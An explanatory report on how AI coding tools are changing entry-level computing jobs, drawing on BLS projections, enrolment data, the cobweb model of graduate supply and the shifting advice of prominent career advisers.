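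BLS didn't explain the cut in its August release, but plans a detailed article for later in 2026. One possible reason is that job growth has slowed. Developer employment rose by about 98,000 between 2022 and 2023, but by only 26,000 over the next two years, or about 0.8 per cent a year. The new projection works out at about 1 per cent a year, close to that recent pace. Bessen's count of developers, which uses different data, shows much faster growth since 2022, so the recent growth rate is itself uncertain.

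Forecasts for the smaller occupations have been less accurate. By 2024 there were already more data scientists than BLS had projected for 2032. Programmers lost more jobs in two years than BLS had expected them to lose in ten, and the number of testers and web developers fell when it had expected strong growth. Some of this may be relabelling, since a company that renames its analysts "data scientists" moves those jobs from one occupation to another in the statistics. Forecast growth for network architects rose from 3.5 to 13.4 per cent from one year's edition to the next.

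### How the projections are made

BLS makes its employment projections in six steps. It projects the labour force, the whole economy, what each kind of buyer will purchase, the output of each industry, the number of people each industry will employ, and finally how many of them will work in each occupation.

The last step matters most here, because a difference of one percentage point in the assumed share can turn strong growth into a small decline. Suppose an industry employs a million people, 5 per cent of them developers. If BLS expects the industry to grow to 1.1 million and the developers' share to rise to 5.5 per cent, it projects 60,500 developers instead of 50,000, a rise of 21 per cent. If it expects the same industry growth but thinks AI will push the share down to 4.5 per cent, it projects 49,500 developers, a fall of 1 per cent.

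BLS adjusts its projections for a new technology only where there is convincing evidence of a change, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. By default, it assumes productivity will rise about as fast as it has in the past. It also assumes full employment in the final year of each projection, so it never projects a general surplus of workers.

BLS's projection methods leave little room for a large effect of AI. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, BLS would project higher output but the same employment. AI will help some industries more than others, but BLS has no data on which ones and prefers not to guess. BLS warns in its technical note that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has historically.

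BLS defends its caution on the grounds that occupations combine many tasks, employers need time to reorganise work around a new tool, and past technologies changed employment gradually. This is a reasonable default for most of the 831 occupations it covers, but it is weakest for programming, where workers adopted AI early and the tools have improved fastest. Bessen estimates that output per developer has grown about 50% faster since 2022 than it did over the previous two decades.

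Faster progress wouldn't necessarily make the forecast too optimistic, because higher productivity would create more jobs than BLS projects if demand for software were elastic enough. BLS (2025) made a version of this argument in the edition for 2023 to 2033, which expected companies to need developers to build and maintain AI systems. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives some of the reasoning behind that edition in case studies, which use what BLS knew in June 2024, before coding agents were on sale.

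### The AI exposure categories

In August BLS also began sorting occupations by their exposure to AI, using a combination of five outside measures described in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three are estimates of how much of an occupation's work AI could help with. The other two come from records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do.

BLS first gave every occupation a percentile rank on each measure. An occupation's score on the three estimates is the middle rank, so ranks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 give a score of 0.90. Its score on the two usage measures is the average rank, so ranks of 0.80 and 0.70 give 0.75. An algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of scores into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

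The top category contains 206 of the 831 occupations, or a quarter. The News International reports that it includes software developers and data scientists, and TechInformed reports that it includes web developers. Customer service representatives are also in it. BLS expects data scientist jobs to grow by 34.6 per cent and customer service representative jobs to fall by 5 per cent, a loss of 141,800 jobs. A student therefore can't use the category to choose between technology jobs, and BLS warns that it is not a forecast of employment, pay or replacement.

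The categories have other weaknesses. The three estimates reflect what AI could do by mid-2023, before coding agents arrived in 2025. Because BLS ranks occupations against each other, an equal improvement in AI across all of them would leave every category unchanged. The measures also treat an occupation as a list of separate tasks, leaving out the links between them that might protect an engineer's job. And they don't distinguish automation from assistance, although young workers' employment has suffered mainly where people use AI to automate.

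### Recent hiring, role by role

Good hiring data by role are scarce. Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study comes closest to a test. Its estimates for junior hiring were negative in coding-heavy roles, including testing, and positive in other roles, including infrastructure and cybersecurity. These results fit the official outlook fairly well for testers and security, but the estimates for individual roles are imprecise and predate the spread of coding agents.

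Machine learning and AI engineers build systems around AI models, and some train the models. BLS has no separate category for them and probably counts most among software developers, data scientists or research scientists. Demand is growing, since jobs with AI in the title account for much of the recent rise in developer postings. But most of that rise was in senior roles, and research jobs usually require a master's degree, so few beginners start here. A more common opening is the kind Hollingsworth and Forster described, helping a smaller business use AI. Such a job may have an ordinary title, and Westby and colleagues found no extra emphasis on specialist AI skills in junior software ads.

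Security is a good second job but a difficult first one. BLS lists less than five years of related experience, often in network administration, as the usual requirement, though some people enter with a high school diploma, industry training and certificates. The jobs that used to lead into security are shrinking. In its 2023 to 2033 edition, BLS expected the number of network administrators to fall, and it expects user support jobs to fall 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to CareerFitter's *Computer Support Specialist*. A student who wants a security career therefore needs a plan for the two or three years before it. AI both reduces and increases demand for analysts, since models that find weaknesses quickly do some of an analyst's work but also give companies more weaknesses to fix. BLS cites companies' growing use of AI as a reason to expect more security jobs, though it has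 cut its forecast by a third since the 2023 to 2033 edition.

Data analysis does take beginners, and O'Bannon ranks it among the leading entry-level roles. Analysts answer questions such as which clinics have the most missed appointments, and data scientists also build statistical models to predict them. The growth figure in the table is for data scientists and may not apply to analysts. A junior analyst's routine work, such as writing a database query and charting the result, is also easy to specify and check, which makes it the kind of work agents do well. Knowing how the data was recorded protects the job. For example, an analyst might know that a clinic only appeared to improve because in March it changed how it records cancellations.

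IT support is the easiest of these jobs to enter and the worst paid. User support specialists typically need some college courses, though a high school diploma with certificates can be enough. Network support pays more than user support, with a median of $76,220 in May 2025, according to *Computer Support Specialists*, a careers guide that reproduces the official figures. A computing graduate who takes a user support job would probably count as underemployed. BLS expects speech and language software to handle more of the customer service contacts that staff handle now, and resetting a password over chat is a similar task. Support that involves replacing broken machines in person should last longer.

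The AI boom is creating work in data centres that AI can't easily do. BLS expects the industry that includes computing infrastructure and web hosting to add 120,400 jobs by 2035, an increase of 25.1 per cent. That counts everyone the industry employs, from accountants to network engineers, and much of the growth depends on companies continuing to spend heavily on AI. Technicians who install, connect and replace servers can often start without a bachelor's degree. Computing graduates can earn more by designing and running the networks, but those jobs usually require some years of experience.

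Some AI and software companies place engineers, often called forward-deployed engineers, with customers to adapt the company's product to each customer's systems. At the hospital, such an engineer would watch how receptionists handle cancellations, connect an AI agent to the booking records and stay until it worked. Much of the job is finding out what to build, and agents still do little of that. BLS has no category for the job. The nearest are systems analysts, with expected growth of 10.7 per cent in the 2023 to 2033 edition, and sales engineers, at 5.5 per cent for 2024 to 2034 in BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026). People more often move into this work a few years into a career, because working alone with a customer takes judgement that most employers look for in experienced staff. Graduates who have already built something for a real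 organisation have the best chance of starting in the role.

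## Could fewer computing students lead to a shortage later?

A shortage is possible in the 2030s, but it may not help beginners. American computing enrolment has fallen by about a fifth in two years, so fewer new graduates should be looking for jobs by about 2030. Enrolment also fell sharply after the dot-com crash of 2000. Demand for software recovered within a few years, and students who had enrolled despite the slump started on good pay. Economists call this alternation of gluts and shortages a cobweb cycle. The cycle will repeat only if employers want new graduates again, and AI makes that less certain than it was in 2004.

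### How far enrolment has fallen

The fullest figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit whose records cover about 97 per cent of American college enrolments. They count everyone studying computer and information sciences, which includes information technology as well as computer science. The table shows year-on-year changes from the Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026), its *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) and its Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

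| Term | Undergraduates, four-year colleges | Undergraduates, two-year colleges | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | – | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −11.2% | – |
| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |

The number of computing undergraduates at four-year colleges fell 8.1 per cent in fall 2025, to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Some reports give a much smaller fall of 3.6 per cent, but in the Center's data that figure applies to colleges that mainly award two-year associate degrees and also offer some bachelor's degrees. *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) sets it beside a figure of 8.4 per cent for four-year colleges as if the two measured the same thing.

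A further fall of 12.4 per cent would take computing enrolment to about 531,000, compared with roughly 659,000 in fall 2024. Palmer and Knott (2026) report in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that the latest figures cover only about 46 per cent of institutions and that the Clearinghouse will publish final ones in January, so this estimate is rough. Undergraduate enrolment in all subjects rose 0.6 per cent over the same year, so the decline is specific to computing.

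Enrolment in computer science alone has fallen faster than in the wider group. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that four-year computer science programmes had 148,886 students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. Enrolment fell 11 per cent from 2024 to 2025 but was still 39 per cent higher than in 2018.

The Computing Research Association's survey report *Bachelor's Programs* covers 83 departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. New computer science majors in these departments fell 12.9 per cent in 2025, from 23,712 to 20,664. Total enrolment fell only 4.1 per cent because it still included the large classes that entered earlier. Those classes are now graduating, and the departments awarded a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees in 2025, up 12.8 per cent in a year.

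Beginners will face heavy competition for some time yet. In *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark*, a Revelio Labs analysis, Wilkie-Rogers (2026) expects graduations to peak with the class of 2026. The Computing Research Association's figures suggest a later peak, because the number of new majors peaked in 2024 and students take about four years to graduate.

Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI and a fall in international students were both reducing enrolment. The fall in international students fits the decline in graduate programmes better than the decline in undergraduate ones. Across all subjects, international graduate enrolment fell 5.9 per cent in fall 2025, but international undergraduate enrolment rose 3.2 per cent.

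Computing students are also more likely to leave college. Of those who began a bachelor's degree in computer science in fall 2024, 85.0 per cent were still studying a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields. In engineering it was 93.1 per cent.

### Where students are going instead

Many students seem to be choosing other technical subjects. In spring 2026, engineering gained 41,000 students and health professions gained 61,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment* (2026). Nearly 80,000 students were taking data science or data analytics by fall 2025, five years after the government gave those subjects their own category. Wilkie-Rogers found students moving towards finance and mechanical engineering, where the starting-pay advantage is growing while computer science's is shrinking.

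These are totals for each subject, so they can't show whether a would-be programmer became a mechanical engineer or a nurse. This matters for a future shortage because an engineer could still take a software job, but a nurse probably would not. AI teaching is also spreading into other subjects. The University of Florida offers more than 200 AI-related courses across all 16 of its colleges, and 14,000 students a year enrol in them.

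Computer science graduates also move into other fields. Between 2009 and 2014, more than 40 per cent of Americans with computer science degrees worked in other occupations, as Bound and Morales (2018) show in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*.

### The cobweb model

Students choose a degree based on today's job market but start work about four years later. If many of them choose computing because pay is high, they graduate together and pay falls. Low pay then discourages the next students, and four years later employers complain of a shortage. Economists call this a cobweb cycle because of the shape it traces on a graph of supply and demand.

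Suppose 80,000 computing students graduate each year and start on $80,000, and everyone who enrols graduates. Every drop of 1,000 graduates raises starting pay by $1,000, because employers have to compete harder for those who remain, and every $1,000 cut in starting pay leads 500 students to choose something else. A slump then permanently lowers what employers will pay for a given number of graduates by $24,000.

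| Year | Graduates | Starting pay | Students who enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slump | 80,000 | $80,000 | 80,000 |
| 0 | 80,000 | $56,000 | 68,000 |
| 4 | 68,000 | $68,000 | 74,000 |
| 8 | 74,000 | $62,000 | 71,000 |
| 12 | 71,000 | $65,000 | 72,500 |

Students who enrol in year 0, when pay is lowest, earn $68,000 when they graduate. That higher pay encourages students to enrol in year 4, but they earn $62,000 when they graduate. The swings shrink until the market settles at 72,000 graduates and pay of $64,000.

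If demand instead recovered fully by year 4, that year's 68,000 graduates would start on $92,000, which is $36,000 more than in the slump. The smaller class would account for only $12,000 of the rise and employers' renewed demand for the other $24,000, so someone counting on the cycle to raise their pay is relying mostly on demand recovering.

The economist Richard Freeman fitted the cobweb model to data on American engineers from 1948 to 1972 in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976). A standard example, used in the National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market*, is the founding of NASA in 1958, which raised demand for engineers faster than universities could train them. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, extended Freeman's analysis to 1986 and found that the model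 still tracked enrolment closely. It also found that research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' were important influences on enrolment.

Kuehn and Salzman give two reasons why engineering is prone to such cycles. The training is long and follows a fixed sequence, so supply lags behind demand. Companies also can't easily find substitutes for engineers, so pay can rise steeply in the meantime.

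Real students are less short-sighted than those in the cobweb model. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) modelled students who weigh the pay they expect over a career, the appeal of other professions and the number of engineers already in training. They compared versions in which students looked at past, current or likely future pay, and concluded that students look ahead. For example, fewer freshmen choose engineering when many others are already enrolled, because they expect to graduate into a crowded job market. Enrolment therefore swings less than the simple cobweb model predicts. By the same logic, if enough students today expect a shortage in 2031, they will enrol and prevent it.

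Looking ahead helps less when the market changes direction. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, participants discussing an earlier version of the model pointed out that turning points show up in the data only years later. Students choosing in 2026 have to guess whether demand for beginners will recover at all, and the engineers Ryoo and Rosen studied offer no precedent for that.

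### After the dot-com crash

The crash is the closest test of the model for computing. Between fall 2000 and fall 2007, new computer science majors at departments that award doctorates fell from 15,958 to 7,915, according to the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008). Total enrolment almost halved from its 2001–02 peak, and degrees fell 43 per cent in the three years to 2006–07. This was the second such bust. American computer science degrees had nearly quadrupled to more than 42,000 between 1980 and 1986, then dropped to around 25,000 a year for part of the 1990s.

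After the dot-com crash, hiring recovered years before enrolment did. In August 2004, China Daily's *Fewer US students choose computer majors* reported that technology firms might be rebounding, while the University of Texas at Austin expected its computing enrolment to fall from 1,465 to about 1,275. According to Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*, a history by the computer scientist Eric Roberts, hiring was back at its pre-crash rate by 2004, but students did not return until after 2007.

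Roberts blames a widespread belief that companies would automate programming jobs or send them to cheaper countries. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, reported in 2006 that offshoring had grown a great deal in five years, but that the United States had more IT jobs than at the height of the boom. Some academics shared the fear. In 2008, Stephen Andriole of Villanova University predicted fewer programming jobs and asked whether universities should keep training programmers.

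Falling relative pay may have given students a better reason to hesitate than Roberts allows. Bound and Morales found that computer scientists' pay, relative to that of all graduates, rose almost 20 per cent between 1995 and 2000 and then fell until 2006. The number of new computing majors stopped falling in 2006 and rose slightly in 2007. Enrolment therefore turned at about the same time as relative pay, as the cobweb model would predict, so false beliefs about offshoring may have deterred fewer students than Roberts suggests.

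### What those who enrolled anyway earned

American students who chose computing during the slump did well. CIO Insight's *Computer Science Grads See Boost in Salaries* (2007) cites a study that found starting offers about 15 per cent higher than before the crash, though that figure may not be adjusted for inflation. The class of 2010 would mostly have enrolled in 2006, when interest in computing was near its lowest, and they graduated soon after a severe recession. Sears (2010) reported that starting pay for computer science graduates still averaged $61,112, among the highest of any subject.

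Better evidence comes from Sweden, whose IT boom and bust closely resembled America's. *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off* (Liu, 2024) uses official earnings records to compare IT graduates with other graduates of the same year who attended the same schools and colleges and earned similar marks at 15 or 16. The table converts some of the results into percentages.

| Graduating class | Pay gap in first year | After four years | After ten years |
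|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +16% | +6% | +8% |
| 2004 | −13% | +9% | +4% |
| 2007 | +2% | +11% | +3% |

The class of 2004 chose IT around the peak and graduated into the slump. The class of 2007 probably enrolled around 2003 or 2004, when prospects looked bad, and started roughly level with its peers. This timing fits the cobweb model, but the share of Swedish students taking IT subjects hardly changed over these years and even rose slightly for the classes of 2004 and 2005, so scarcity can't explain the recovery. Returning demand and graduates' willingness to move are better explanations.

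Much of the recovery also took place outside the IT sector. About 60 per cent of IT graduates in the class of 2000 started in the sector, compared with 20 per cent in the class of 2003. Ten years later, those who graduated in the bust were still about 15 percentage points less likely to work there, but many had found well-paid jobs elsewhere. Liu left out people with very low annual earnings, including some who had no work, so the early losses were probably larger than the table shows.

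### Why the pattern may not repeat

The dot-com slump began when investors stopped paying for software, and when funding returned, companies needed people to write it. This time the technology itself can do much of a new graduate's work. In the worked example, a second, equal fall in demand would leave the 68,000 graduates of year 4 earning $44,000, less than the pay that had driven others away. The automation warnings of the early 2000s were wrong, which is a reason to be sceptical of today's, but programmers in 2004 were not competing with tools that could finish a day's work from a written request.

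AI also undermines one of the two conditions that Kuehn and Salzman describe, the lack of substitutes. *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* notes that when specialists are expensive, employers may use software instead or give some of the tasks to technicians. A company that can't find enough junior developers in 2031 could give more work to AI agents, or hire a mechanical engineer who programs with AI. Either would limit how much a shortage raised beginners' pay.

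New graduates will have to compete with people already looking for work. Engineers who lost their jobs after three years can apply for openings that require two years of experience, and many graduates from the record classes of 2025 and 2026 are still searching. In Sweden's bust, experienced IT workers mostly stayed in the sector by moving to lower-paying firms, while new graduates had to look elsewhere. If American engineers do the same, employers will hire them first when the market recovers.

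Immigration might ease a shortage. Foreign workers rose from 10.6 per cent of America's computer scientists in 1994 to 26.8 per cent in 2015, according to Bound and Morales. In the National Academies' account of the cobweb model, work visas let the supply of workers adjust within a year. A much higher visa fee would limit that adjustment, and employers might then offer American graduates more pay or send the work abroad.

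The drop in graduates would also be small compared with the existing workforce. If four-year computing enrolment settled at about 531,000, colleges would produce at most about 32,000 fewer computing graduates a year than at the 2024 level. If 40 per cent of those would have worked in other fields anyway, software would lose about 19,000 entrants a year, or roughly 1 per cent of America's 1.7 million developers. That loss would matter if it continued for ten years, but not if it were limited to one small class.

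Aaron Reed, who runs the for-profit Neumont University in Utah, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment and renewed demand could eventually leave employers short of qualified graduates. Neumont sells computing degrees, so it benefits if students believe this. Damia Sargent, who graduated from Neumont in 2026 with $96,000 of debt, was working as a fast-food cashier while looking for a web developer job.

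A shortage of experienced engineers, which IBM fears, would not help new graduates quickly either. A student who starts a degree in 2027 would graduate in 2031 and would not have eight or ten years' experience until around 2040.

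## What do career advisers now recommend?

Most well-known advisers still tell young people to learn some programming, but few now promise a programming job. Several have changed their advice since 2022, in different directions. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2024 that children needn't learn to program, but now warns against discouraging graduates from software engineering. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours praised the profession's job security in 2022 and is now much less sure of it. Advisers sometimes seem to disagree because one may be talking about a school course and another about a career. Nearly all of them also benefit if people take their advice.

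| Adviser | Earlier advice | More recent advice | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng, founder of Coursera | More people should code (March 2025) | The same (December 2025) | Sells online courses |
| Hadi Partovi, Code.org | Employers have 580,000 open computing jobs (2014) | Computing helps in any career (2025) | Promotes computing in schools |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Children needn't learn to program (2024) | Don't put graduates off software engineering (2026) | Sells the chips that run AI |
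| Amjad Masad, Replit | Coding will be "super important" (2023) | Don't learn to code (2025) | Sells a tool that writes software |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | – | A literature degree can be useful in AI (2026) | Sells a coding agent |
| 80,000 Hours | Software engineering has "good job security" (2022) | Learning to code is a "much more ambiguous" choice (2026) | Wants readers to work on problems such as AI safety |

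### More people should code

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks that each time programming has become easier, it has become a better time to start. *Learn the Language of Software* (2025), a letter he published that March, traces the progress from punchcards to keyboards, then to higher-level languages and now to AI assistants. In it, Ng quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in the 1960s that programmers were far likelier to become extinct than all-powerful. Ng expects today's warnings to look like "some of the worst career advice ever given", and he repeated the point that December, according to *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans* (2025).

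Simon was wrong about software developers but closer to right about computer programmers in the narrow sense, whose numbers are shrinking. With the older tools, someone still had to write the program, but a coding agent can finish many small tasks from a written request. Employers used to give those tasks to beginners, so Ng's history is a better guide to the size of the profession than to a graduate's chances of entering it.

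He also argues that scientists, marketers and recruiters should learn enough code to tell an AI tool exactly what they want, an argument that would hold even if no one hired programmers. When he needed background images for a course, his own instructions to the image generator Midjourney produced poor results. A collaborator who had studied art history did much better because he could name styles, palettes and artists. That took knowledge of art's vocabulary rather than skill at painting, so the story better supports learning how software works than spending years writing it by hand.

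The letter also advertises a course from Ng's company on building apps with AI coding agents. The newsletter The AI Corner reports that Ng thinks most universities are still training students for the jobs of 2022 instead of those of 2028. He advises new graduates to fill the gap with online courses from Coursera, which he founded, DeepLearning.AI, which he runs, or Udemy. A short course costs little, though, so someone who takes one and never works in software has lost only a few weeks.

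University departments have more at stake because they recommend a whole degree. Their enrolment is falling, and they need students to justify their budgets. Their best evidence is that young computer science graduates earn far more than most other young graduates and are less often underemployed. Those figures date from 2024, before companies could buy coding agents, so they are a weak guide for the class of 2031.

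### Learn computing, but don't count on a coding job

The people who campaigned for computing classes now put less emphasis on jobs. Partovi and Tarika Barrett of Girls Who Code defend them mainly as general education. Partovi's organisation, Code.org, has moved from its Hour of Code to an Hour of AI. In 2025 the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing charity, also argued for teaching children to code.

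The new argument, that programming helps people think or makes them better at other jobs, is more modest than the old one and probably more accurate. It is also harder to check, because falling vacancies can't disprove it. Organisations that teach computing can use it to justify their courses whatever happens to developers' jobs. But a pupil who takes one course gives up little and keeps every other option open.

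Many advisers recommend combining computing with another subject. 80,000 Hours supports this with research by the economist David Deming. Outside computing, jobs that require mathematical skills have made up a shrinking share of American employment for decades, and their pay has grown more slowly than average. Jobs that require social skills have grown, and jobs that require both technical and social skills have grown most. This pattern favours an engineer who can interview a hospital's receptionists as well as build its booking system. But it emerged before AI could write code, and a biologist who can ask an AI agent to analyse an experiment now has less need to program.

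In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought it plausible that spending one or two months learning to program had become more worthwhile, since AI makes learning faster and lets a newcomer build more. He thought spending years on it might have become less worthwhile. Todd offered no measurements, but his reasoning fits what has happened to hiring, because the return on years of study depends more on finding a first job in software than the return on a month or two does.

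Other advice focuses on using AI. Huang wants parents to keep their children in school and using AI, according to Kanchwala's *'Keep Kids In School & Get Them Using AI'*, but admits that he can't predict which career will pay best. 80,000 Hours' top piece of advice is to learn to use AI for real work, though it concedes that this has become a cliché.

Employers only partly agree, since Westby and colleagues found no extra emphasis on specialist AI skills in junior software advertisements. A skill that millions of people can pick up in a few weeks also won't distinguish an applicant for long. Jack Zemke's AI search tool helped him get his first job, which suggests that employers want proof that an applicant has made something useful more than a certificate in using AI.

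### Don't learn to code

Masad, whose company Replit lets people build apps and websites with AI, reached this position in stages. In Reach Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on Future of Coding and Taste in AI* (2023), he told fellow founders that a little coding had become enough to make something useful, which it had not been two or three years earlier. In March 2025 he wrote on X that he no longer thought people should learn to code, a "bittersweet realization" after years of encouraging them to do so, according to Slashdot's *'No Longer Think You Should Learn To Code'*. The second view could follow from the first, since AI could keep reducing the amount of code a beginner needs to know until it reaches zero.

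NDTV's *Replit CEO Explains Why Learning To Code Is Pointless In AI Era* (2025) reported that Masad agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write nearly all code. Amodei had predicted that the share could reach 90 per cent within six months, and by October 2025 he said it had at Anthropic. Masad was therefore right about how quickly AI would take over writing code at the leading companies, but people there still had to direct and check most of the work.

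Masad's own experience is a reason to doubt that beginners can skip learning. He told the technology newsletter Platformer that working with AI was like having a "genius intern" who was also sloppy and bad at ideas. He had to direct it, but he felt he could do anything with it, and he had used it to train a chess program. Masad was a founding engineer at Codecademy, which taught people to program, so he is well placed to notice the AI's mistakes. Someone who has never programmed may miss them, which is a much bigger problem in software that handles patients' records than in a chess program. Replit also gains customers when people who can't program decide that they don't need to learn.

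In April 2026, Alon Chen, a former Google marketing executive, similarly called coding "obsolete" for Gen Z, according to Royle (2026). Chen began programming at 12 and built his career on it. Both he and Masad succeeded in technology after learning to code.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company recruits more people with long experience than it used to, because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". A senior researcher once needed a large team to run experiments, but Claude now does much of that work. Clark expects the same change to hit the wider economy hard.

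The headline about junior engineers is stronger than Clark's own claim. He has also described Anthropic's hiring as a barbell, with more senior experts and more juniors who are fluent with AI, and fewer people in between. In the wider market for developers, by contrast, the mid-level share of vacancies has held steady and the entry-level share has shrunk. Anthropic is a poor example for most employers, because it can choose among some of the world's strongest applicants and its staff use its newest models. But its preference for experience matches what Raymond and Dillon found at large companies that adopted Copilot.

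Clark is a former journalist with a degree in English literature. He told a conference in April 2026 that the degree had taught him history and "the stories that we tell ourselves about the future", which turned out to be very relevant to AI, Fortune (2026) reported. One billionaire's career is weak evidence for getting a literature degree, but it is better evidence that people without technical degrees can do well at technology companies, often in jobs other than programming.

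### Jensen Huang's two messages

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made the best-known case against learning to code. In February 2024 he said that for 10 or 15 years almost everyone on a conference stage had called it vital for young people to learn computer science. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code* reported that he now thought "almost exactly the opposite". He argued that if computers could understand ordinary language, everyone would be a programmer, and people could concentrate on biology, education, manufacturing or farming. When journalists asked him about it again at Nvidia's GTC conference that year, he said people should learn all kinds of skills and compared coding to juggling, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO says don't give up learning new skills*.

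In May 2026 Jensen Huang said it would be "hurtful" if pessimists convinced graduates not to become software engineers and the country then needed more of them than ever. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports his explanation that coding is an engineer's task, but the job's purpose is to solve problems, connect ideas and notice new needs. Later that month he told a Singaporean broadcaster that parents needn't push their children into AI careers, because storytelling, the arts and design would still matter (Fortune, 2026). In July he said his engineers were happier building AI agents than writing Python, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says his engineers would rather build agents than write code*.

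Huang's two views could be consistent, since in 2024 he was talking about children learning programming languages and in 2026 about graduates choosing a profession in which AI writes the code. But a 16-year-old who dropped computing after hearing his 2024 advice would be less prepared to follow his 2026 advice. He also doesn't explain how people will learn to judge software if they never learn to write it.

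The evidence he uses in 2026 supports the prospects of the profession as a whole better than those of graduates. He points to rising demand for software engineers on Indeed, but the increase in postings has been mostly for senior roles. He also argues that pessimists treat the demand for code as fixed at a billion lines a day, when the world needs a trillion. That thousandfold increase would create jobs only if each engineer's output rose less than a thousandfold.

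Nvidia has a stake in how the public sees AI, though it has no obvious stake in what students choose, because it sells chips whether AI replaces engineers or helps them. In 2024, Huang used his message to advertise what AI could do. He gave his 2026 message in an interview where he called predictions that AI would eliminate half of entry-level jobs "ridiculous". Either message could be sincere, but both suited the company at the time.

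### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers that do good, is the best case to study because it published its reasoning at each stage. Around 2015, it encouraged readers to learn to code and enter data science. That advice worked well. The number of American software developers rose from about 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024, according to the household survey that 80,000 Hours cites.

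In *Software engineering*, a review published by 80,000 Hours in February 2022, Benjamin Hilton described the career as having high pay, good working conditions and promising demand. He cited an official forecast of 22 per cent growth between 2020 and 2030, compared with 8 per cent for all occupations. He reported that many people the organisation had advised got junior jobs within a year by attending a bootcamp, though he warned that some bootcamps were poor. He presented AI as a field that needed more engineers, especially to make it safe, and not as a threat to their jobs.

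| | 2022 review | Todd's 2025 article | 2026 guide and interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning basic programming | Useful in almost any career | One or two months may be worth more than before | "Much more ambiguous" |
| Software engineering as a career | Secure, with promising demand | Uncertain | Better for experienced engineers than for beginners |
| How to start | Self-teaching, a bootcamp, a degree or internships | Use AI to solve real problems, perhaps at a start-up | Learn skills that become more valuable as AI improves |
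| How AI affects engineers | Creates jobs in AI safety | Does coding better than most other work | Turns each engineer into a manager of agents |

The main reason for the change was that developers train AI models partly by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding correct answers. Programming suits this method because a computer can check the result immediately. Nobody can quickly grade a decision about how to run a company, so Todd expects AI to learn that kind of work more slowly. In the 2025 article he put coding, mathematics and data science among the skills with an uncertain future.

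Todd's reassurance to engineers in that article has already weakened. He noted that AI could do only about an hour's software work, while real projects took days, needed a team and involved a huge body of existing code. Within 18 months, METR's estimates of the length of task AI could do had reached as high as 27 hours. Todd's points about teams and existing code have held up better, since agents still do much worse on the work employees actually give them than on test tasks.

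By the time of its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours had also seen signs that companies were hiring fewer junior engineers, while senior employment and average pay rose. In 2022, Hilton had written that many organisations 80,000 Hours works with struggled to hire very talented software engineers. Describing its surveys in 2026, Todd said technical researchers would still be welcome, but many organisations lacked people for communications and for operations work such as management and accounting.

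The guide recommends looking for valuable skills that pass at least two of four tests, rather than aiming for one occupation. In software, writing routine code and directing the AI agents that write it score very differently on these tests.

| Test | Writing routine code | Directing and checking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to automate | No | Yes, for now |
| More useful as AI spreads | No | Yes |
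| Produces something people want far more of | Probably | Probably |
| Hard for others to learn | Less than it was | Yes |

Routine coding passes only the test of whether society could use far more of what it produces. Todd lists software as an example, along with healthcare and luxury travel. The work in the last column passes all four tests, but it takes experience that beginners used to gain by writing routine code. In 2022, Hilton wrote that junior engineers usually spend about three years completing small, clearly specified tasks, the kind that agents now do best.

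Todd was optimistic about people already in the profession when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 7 May 2026. He said engineers felt busier than before, because each now managed perhaps ten agents and couldn't review code as fast as the agents produced it. He warned against leaving a field while its value is still rising. He also doubted that a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber, because the pay gap is large and might take a long time to close. For someone already undecided between college and a trade, he thought the case for a trade had become stronger.

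He compared engineers with radiologists, whose jobs people have long expected AI to take. The number of American radiologists grew from 29,530 in 2021 to 31,960 in 2023. One Canadian study that 80,000 Hours cites followed 14 radiologists and found they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. The comparison is useful but makes software jobs look safer than they are. The medical profession controls who may practise radiology, while a company can let an AI agent do any engineering task. Junior developers also probably spend a larger share of their time than radiologists do on work that AI does well.

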